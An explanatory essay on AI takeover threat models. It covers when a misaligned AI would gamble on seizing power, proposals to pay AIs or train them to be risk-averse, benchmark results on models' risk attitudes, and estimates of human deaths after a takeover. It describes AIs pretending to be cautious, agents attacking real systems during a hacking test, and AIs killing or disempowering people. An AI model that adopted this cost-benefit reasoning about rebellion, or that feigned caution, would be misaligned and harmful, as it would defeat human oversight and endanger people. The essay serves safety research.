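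The protection also depends on how much an AI loses by failing. Suppose it has a chance *f* of keeping its share after a failed bid, perhaps because people blame a malfunction. It then bids when

*p* > *u*(*s*) × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *f* × *u*(*s*))

For the mixed AI, the required chance of success falls from 99% to 91% if *f* is 0.9, and to about 50% if *f* is 0.99. An AI that could try repeatedly without anyone noticing would risk almost nothing by doing so.

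### Seeking control for the sake of security

Even an AI that could be fully satisfied with limited resources may want power, because others could take away what it has. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI with all the resources it wanted could still fear that people would build a rival.

Suppose a satiable AI has everything it needs for a project that must last 100 years, and each year there is a fixed risk that someone destroys the project. If the AI took over, the project would be completely safe. The AI should try to take over when its chance of succeeding is greater than the chance that the project survives if the AI doesn't try.

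| Yearly risk to the project | Chance it survives 100 years | The AI bids when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 99% |

A satiable AI with nervous rivals could therefore be more dangerous than a square-root AI that felt secure. The table probably overstates the case for a bid for world control, since an AI that succeeded might still face revolts, and its own copies might turn against it.

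An AI might also be able to protect itself without ruling the world. It could keep spare copies where nobody else could reach them, or rely on an agreement that let it inspect other AI projects. To prevent a rival superintelligence, it would need to control advanced chips but not farms, schools or courts. People would lose the important ability to build an AI that could challenge it, but they might keep nearly all their resources and run most of their own affairs. If the all-or-nothing claim is right, partial outcomes like this are unlikely.

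How far the AI would go depends on how much effort it would take to get that security. If watching every chip factory for centuries took more effort than removing the people who might build new ones, a satiable AI that cared nothing for people might remove them. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a satiable AI's goals need not be modest, since an AI that would stop at one galaxy could still want all of ours.

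### Paying AIs that are cheap to satisfy

A satiable goal gives an AI no reason to hold back if people leave the goal unmet. An AI that expects to get nothing has *s* = 0 and *u*(*s*) = 0, so any chance of winning is worth taking. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Alex Mallen, March 2026) therefore argues that developers should give AIs what they want when doing so takes few resources, as long as the AIs haven't been caught behaving dangerously.

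Mallen uses hunger as a comparison. Wanting food isn't a sign of bad character, but almost anyone will steal if stealing is the only way to eat. The most likely equivalent in an AI is a desire for high scores, which training could easily produce. If the AI didn't care whether the score changed the deployed model, a developer could give it a perfect score after every task at almost no cost.

To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a real choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was indifferent, and then pay that amount during normal work. In theory, an AI with only cheap wants would then rebel only if

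chance of success > 0.99 × chance that the developers keep paying

Redwood Research's essay identifies three ways this could fail: the AI might also have goals that take a lot of resources to satisfy, it might be very confident of winning, or it might not trust the developers. The third is a serious problem because developers control most of what an AI sees. If the AI thought there was only a 60% chance that they would keep paying it, it would rebel with a 59% chance of winning. Overconfidence could lead a weak AI to rebel as a strong one would, and Mallen suspects today's models are often overconfident.

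The first failure could make payment counterproductive. In one of Mallen's examples, 90% of an AI's motivation comes from cheap wants and 10% from an ambitious, misaligned goal. Once developers have met the cheap wants, the AI directs everything it does toward the ambitious goal. This is consistent with the calculation for the mixed AI above because, as Mallen notes, the satisfied wants still make the AI reluctant to risk being caught. But when the AI can advance the ambitious goal safely, those wants no longer give it a reason to do something else.

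Mallen says payment won't work indefinitely, because AIs "vastly more powerful than humanity" would probably still take control. Payment is meant to make earlier AIs more honest and useful, especially in safety research that people can't easily check. It might also make them lazier, so developers would have to test for that.

Finding out what a model wants is already difficult. Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model chose the donation in one attempt and declined to choose in the other. It generally denied having hidden wants. Two attempts are too few to tell whether that was true, and a summary of its reasoning suggested it thought such wants were unwelcome.

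### Training AIs not to gamble

Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that they would prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. If such an AI turned out to have the wrong goals, it would prefer a small, reliable salary to a rebellion that might fail.

They recommend a particular form of risk aversion, in which an AI with wealth of *w* dollars has utility

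*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

The constant α sets how cautious the AI is. Utility never rises above 1, so even the whole universe is worth only a little more to the AI than a modest sum. The AI also doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer.

Let *q* be the chance, in the AI's opinion, that people will pay what they promise. If failed rebels and unpaid workers both end up with nothing, the payment has to exceed

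−ln(1 − *p*/*q*) / α

The table uses Thornley and MacAskill's example of α = 0.01, with payments rounded up to a whole dollar.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds (*p*) | Chance that people pay (*q*) | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | $22 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 90% | 99% | $240 |
| 99% | 99% | No sum is enough |

Thornley and MacAskill convert the $394 total to a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI with an α 10,000 times smaller would need $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be much less than its work was worth. People therefore have plenty of room for error in how cautious they make the AI. But an AI that was too cautious might steal $10 when it was almost sure to get away with it, instead of working for a larger but less certain wage.

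The method stops working in the last row, because no offer will keep an AI loyal once it is as sure of victory as it is of being paid, however risk-averse it is. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and hope to make deals with earlier AIs, which could reveal that they are misaligned or help align their successors.

A cautious AI might also rebel to prevent something it feared. Thornley and MacAskill imagine a 20% chance of a disaster that a successful takeover would prevent. Rebelling with a 50% chance of success would cut the risk to 10%. They calculate that the AI would still cooperate if it could use its wages to soften the disaster, because with a 51% chance of being paid, its risk of facing the disaster unpaid is only 9.8%. This argument may hold for an AI that cares about the number of paperclips in the world. It is less convincing for an AI that fears its own deletion, which a few hundred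 dollars would hardly soften unless the deal also kept a copy of it safe.

Thornley and MacAskill warn that an extremely risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might drive humanity extinct to rule out even worse fates. They advise developers against giving an AI both this kind of risk aversion and the goal of maximising welfare.

Another objection, from a reader of Forethought's newsletter, was that if cautious AIs rebel only when they are certain to win, people will lose the warning that a failed rebellion would give. The reply was that an AI paid to prove its own misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage. But people might take a real attack more seriously than a paid confession, and some developers would probably respond to a confession by retraining the model until it stopped confessing. If early AIs accept deals and later ones don't need to, the first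 open bid for power could be one that people cannot defeat.

### Whether the training carries over

Developers can't safely test an AI's caution by giving it a real opportunity to take over. They would have to train it on small gambles and hope it stayed cautious when it could take over. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, though they acknowledge the "huge gulf" between that and world domination. An AI that already had ambitious goals could also pretend to be cautious until it had a good opportunity. Thornley and MacAskill hope to teach caution before an AI understands its situation well enough to pretend, and they cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

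In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a different method on four open models, two Qwen and two Gemma. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, gave it to a copy of each model, and trained the original to respond as that copy did. In a typical test question, the model had $70,000 in the bank and chose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. It would lose the $70,000 if its gamble failed. The cautious answer is the smaller prize, although the larger one is worth far more on average.

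The training made the models more cautious, but unevenly. The Gemma models took on the character much more readily than the Qwen models. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best character-trained version of each Qwen model gave the cautious answer at least 90% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on such questions. On Gemma, direct training worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down gambles it should have accepted. Dhoot and colleagues also found that all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. This change was unintended, though it could be a benefit, since an AI with short-term aims has less reason to prepare a takeover.

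In an earlier experiment, Zhang, Thornley and others found that caution learned at low stakes partly carried over to astronomically high ones. These results are encouraging about how models answer questions, but they can't show that a model would give the same answer if it believed the prize was real.

### How today's models treat risk

Without special training, newer models have been moving towards risk neutrality, the attitude that makes an AI hardest to persuade to take a guaranteed amount instead of a gamble. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens and various guaranteed amounts. The tokens had no use outside the game. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral on their scale. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models simply calculate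 the average payoff and choose the higher number.

Anthropic's models were an exception. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than other leading models, and Opus 5.5 often refused to gamble at all. So a model can become more capable without becoming risk-neutral.

The leading models also became more cautious as the stakes rose. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average value, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol valued the gamble at about 8% less than its average payoff, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at about 15% less, and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 24% less. For comparison, an agent with square-root utility would value it at 7% less whatever the stakes. If the same attitudes applied to a bid for power, all four models would need at least a 10% chance of success before they risked a 1% share of the world.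 But the dollars were imaginary and the worst result was half the average prize, so these choices are very weak evidence about how an AI would treat a gamble in which it could lose everything.

Some models also became more cautious when the prize was useful to an AI. When more tokens meant more computer processors for the model itself, Opus 5 took fewer risks, while GPT-5.6 Sol didn't change its behaviour. The experiments measured caution rather than greed, and they don't show whether a model was cautious because it dislikes risk or because it has little use for more processors. Either would make a bid for power less attractive. The experiments also used only even odds, so they provide little evidence about how a model would treat a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

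Other tests suggest that models do have characteristic attitudes to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares how dangerous a model judges a situation to be with how cautiously it then acts. Models generally acted more cautiously when they judged the danger to be greater, but some consistently acted less cautiously than others at the same judged level of danger.

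Gambles may be a poor way to measure attitudes to risk. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 models in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, using lotteries, psychological surveys and real people's dilemmas, such as whether to give up a career and retrain. A model's survey answers predicted how risky its advice would be, but its choices between lotteries did not. Lottery choices also didn't predict which advice people preferred when 254 participants rated advice on their own dilemmas. A model that turns down every bad bet in a laboratory could therefore still act recklessly when carrying out a task, as the agents in the July hacking test did when they attacked real people's systems to finish an exercise.

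## Whether people would survive a complete takeover

An AI that has taken complete control no longer has to weigh risks, so whether people live depends mostly on what it wants and what it would have to give up to spare them. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt finds such confidence implausible. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of all living people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

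Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, but he shows each step of the reasoning. He counts people as dead if an AI alters their minds so much, without their consent, that they become someone else. He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

### Three causes of death

Greenblatt considers three ways a takeover could kill people:

- **Taking power.** An AI might kill people in order to win or to stay in control, and failed attempts along the way might kill many more.
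- **Industrial expansion.** The AI's factories and power plants might boil the oceans or use up the living things that people depend on.
- **A wish to kill or alter people.** AIs learn a great deal about humans in training and might end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific.

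Industrial expansion accounts for most of the extinction risk. Greenblatt expects that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of this expansion. It would need a stronger reason to spare people if doing so meant giving up more.

### The price of sparing people

Protecting people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, in Greenblatt's view, and very likely by less than a year. What an AI that wants to settle space would lose by waiting is the few galaxies that slip out of reach each year. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, puts the number that are still reachable at about four billion. If four slip away each year, then

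cost of a one-year delay = 4 / 4,000,000,000 = one billionth of all resources

and a one-month delay costs less than a tenth of that. Greenblatt also puts the cost at well under a billionth. Leaving Earth intact would be the most expensive option. It would be cheaper to move people into shelters while the oceans boiled, and cheaper still, at perhaps a trillionth, to scan their brains and run them as software.

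Yudkowsky arrives at a similar price in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that Earth still gets daylight would cost it

(Earth's radius / twice its distance from the Sun)² = (6,400 km / 300 million km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. Yudkowsky's point is that being rich makes a gift affordable without supplying a reason to give it. Greenblatt would agree, but a low price does mean that a very weak reason could be enough.

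### How the estimate adds up

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. He sees three main ways it could fall short:

- The AI might be impatient, so that a month's delay costs it far more than a billionth of what it wants. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also be less interested in a takeover and more open to a deal.
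- Several AIs might be racing to expand. One that paused to protect people could lose a large part of its share to the others.
- The AI might never get round to it. People and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, and an AI might be too.

Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt adds a little to this for AIs that care much more than slightly, or that don't want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

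| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| Wish to kill or alter people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| Taking power | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for taking power assume that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. The last column adds up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he guesses that 35% of people would die on average from all causes combined. So

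expected deaths = 25% × 100% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

In a 2023 comment, Greenblatt estimated a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover. He later lowered this to about 20%. Neither figure came from an experiment, so a result calculated from them is less precise than it looks.

### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

A vastly superior AI could take power and keep it without hurting many people. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity would have more reason to kill, because it could not be sure of winning while armies and rival laboratories were still operating. If it gained most but not all of the power, the survivors could still threaten it. Christiano adds that a weak AI might need to make threats and carry them out to get people to back down. If there were many rogue AIs, it would also be more likely that at least one would benefit from a pandemic.

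However, killing people can backfire. An AI might need human allies for a while, and if it was steadily gaining influence, like the AIs in *AI 2027*, a massacre would only provoke resistance. Greenblatt takes the low death toll of most military coups as some evidence that a takeover might not be very deadly, though an AI with its own robots would not depend on the population as coup leaders do.

If this is right, an AI with a decisive advantage might cause the fewest deaths while taking power, and a long, evenly matched struggle might cause the most. A contest that humans had some chance of winning might therefore be more dangerous for the people living through it.

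John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt's notes, expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction. In Levin's view, people would fight rather than let the oceans boil, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are full, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it collapses. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

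Levin gives a 29% chance that AI leaves nobody alive or only a few people in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He concludes that about 89% of people would die on average if there were a takeover. One can reproduce that figure by assuming that the middle group loses half its people and that every takeover falls into the first two groups:

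(29 × 100% + 8 × 50%) / 37 ≈ 89%

That reading assumes away takeovers that kill almost nobody. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were bloodless takeovers, the average would fall to 70%. The airliner comparison is also only suggestive, since the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population and then stopped. Levin's argument about resistance is stronger, but it applies mainly while people can still fight back. Once an AI has effectively all the power, it could stop a revolt without killing everyone.

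### Whether an AI would care even a little

Most of the disagreement is about Greenblatt's 85% estimate for the chance of at least slight care, including care given in exchange for something from others. One reader of the notes accepted the structure of the argument but put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. The table keeps Greenblatt's 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough and leaves out his later adjustments.

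| Chance of a slight motive | Chance that it exists and is enough | Chance that it is missing or too weak |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 68% | 32% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 12% | 10% | 90% |

Nate Soares defends a view close to the bottom row in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). His main argument is that an AI completely indifferent to people could take the energy in Earth's plants and animals as well as the Sun's. He also thinks that killing people would be easier than watching them forever in case they built a second superintelligence. More briefly, he argues that making an AI care about people a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

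Christiano replied in the comments that Soares had explained the easy part. He thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, not 99%, and that killing them would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and humanity spends far more than that on respecting gods that most people don't believe in or on treating fictional characters well. Christiano knew of no plausible account of AI thinking that made it safe to assume an AI wouldn't care at all. He could imagine the chance that it would care slightly being as low as 50%, but not 10%.

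Christiano was more worried about AIs fighting one another. AIs as a group would gain almost nothing by growing a few days faster, but those days could decide which of them wins a war, and an AI fighting one might take whatever people needed to live. Soares replied that he expected one AI to gain a decisive advantage too quickly for long fights over resources. So a close race between AIs could make people less likely to survive a takeover, even though it might give them allies beforehand.

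In the same discussion, Carl Shulman disputed that people would be hard to guard. He argued that an AI civilisation could assign several superintelligent police to every human with far less than a trillionth of its resources. This is a good answer to the fear of a second superintelligence, provided the first AI wants to keep people alive and has already secured its position.

Soares accepted that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expected it to build an improved version of humanity, and he would not count that as survival. He and Yudkowsky compare this to conservation in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a web page for their book. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to edit them. It might also grant every wish, so that everybody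 dies the first time someone wishes for it, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

This shows that "caring a little" covers many bad outcomes, but not that the bad ones are more likely. Many humans have a fairly simple preference for leaving existing beings alone if that is what those beings want. Nesov suggests that people who discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses would not let it die out if saving it took few resources and carried no risk. An AI trained on human writing might pick up a similar attitude.

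Another objection is that an AI that cares slightly about people wouldn't necessarily give them a small share of its resources. Someone who gives a thousandth of their income to charity gives more as they get richer, but someone who would pay $10 to save a tree won't give up a house for it, however many houses they own. A billionth of the reachable universe is four galaxies, and an AI with the second kind of preference might keep them for itself. Greenblatt replied that he meant the first kind, and that most people wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. It is unclear which kind training would produce, and this may matter more than how often an AI says it cares.

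### What happened to the chimpanzees

Humans' treatment of other apes is a popular comparison because humans were the more powerful species. People cleared most of the forests where chimpanzees lived because they wanted the land for other things, not because they hated chimpanzees. They paid little attention to conservation until most of the forest was gone. If AIs treated people the same way, most of humanity might die without any AI intending it.

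But chimpanzees still exist, partly because some people care about them. A billionth of the world's annual income is about $100,000, and people spend much more than that protecting apes and monkeys. The comparison is therefore better evidence for mass death than for extinction, which is roughly the distinction Greenblatt draws.

The comparison with chimpanzees may not support either conclusion very strongly. A contributor to *Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 debate, pointed out that people will build superintelligence, whereas chimpanzees did not build humans, and that there is little reason to expect an AI's mind to work like ours. Building the AI could help people by giving them some influence over what it wants. But they could be worse off if the AI lacks the human sympathies that conservation depends on, as it might.

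Eli Lifland's view is close to Greenblatt's, despite the deadly ending of *AI 2027*. He told AXRP that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans below 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. An AI could move people to Antarctica, for example, with little disruption to its industry. But it might also find human bodies a nuisance or a small risk, and keep only scans of their brains.

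### Being kept alive for someone else

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them as part of a trade. It might one day meet aliens who valued human lives and had something to offer in return. More speculatively, it might cooperate with distant beings it could never contact, reasoning that if it did what they wanted, they would probably do what it wanted. Philosophers call this acausal trade.

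Greenblatt gives such trade slightly more weight than kindness as a reason to expect survival. He argues that only a tiny fraction of powerful beings anywhere would need to care about humans, because keeping us alive would take so few resources. Soares says the version without contact has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely. He thinks an AI might plausibly store people's brain scans and sell them to aliens, but most people who ask why an AI would kill them aren't thinking of being kept by aliens. Nobody can check whether the buyers exist or would choose to spend their resources on us, so the possibility of trade is a weak basis for confidence that people would survive or that they wouldn't.

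### What survivors would keep and lose

People who survived because an AI cared about them could live very well. Nesov argues that a superintelligence would need few resources to give them health, comfort and long lives, and that it would have no use for their labour and so no reason to exploit them as farmers exploit animals. People would fare much worse if the AI kept them for something they produced. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare people kept this way to modern chickens, which farmers have bred to grow so much meat that some can't walk.

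Even the well-treated survivors would have lost nearly everything beyond their own lives and surroundings. They could not remove or overrule the AI. Nesov points out that they could also never become as capable as the AIs, because that takes matter and energy that the AIs would own. In the very distant future, when resources run out everywhere, a civilisation with a tiny share would have to shrink or end sooner.

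Whether survival without power counts as total loss depends on what people value. A comfortable but powerless future could still be an existential catastrophe. Akova (2026) notes in *Not all extinctions are equal* that such catastrophes need not involve extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares call confining humanity to a small enclosure a "cosmic-scale tragedy". Greenblatt also thinks losing control of the future would be very bad, so his lower estimate of deaths hardly changes how much he thinks people should do to prevent a takeover.

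Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so someone who thinks extinction is unlikely should not use it to frighten them. He compared this to climate activists, who should not say that missing the next emissions target will kill everyone. Soares doubted that people would keep those priorities if they thought about it more. In *Levels of Doom* (2025), Nesov offers another explanation for the disagreement. He argues that many people already feel that they have little power and that their lives are fine, so a future without power doesn't sound like doom to them.

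Even citizens with little influence today live among people who need one another's work and can replace their rulers. Survivors of a takeover would instead depend on the AI and all its successors continuing to care about them. If the chance of that care ending were 1% per century, people would have a 97% chance of surviving the 300 years that Greenblatt's estimate covers, but only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years.
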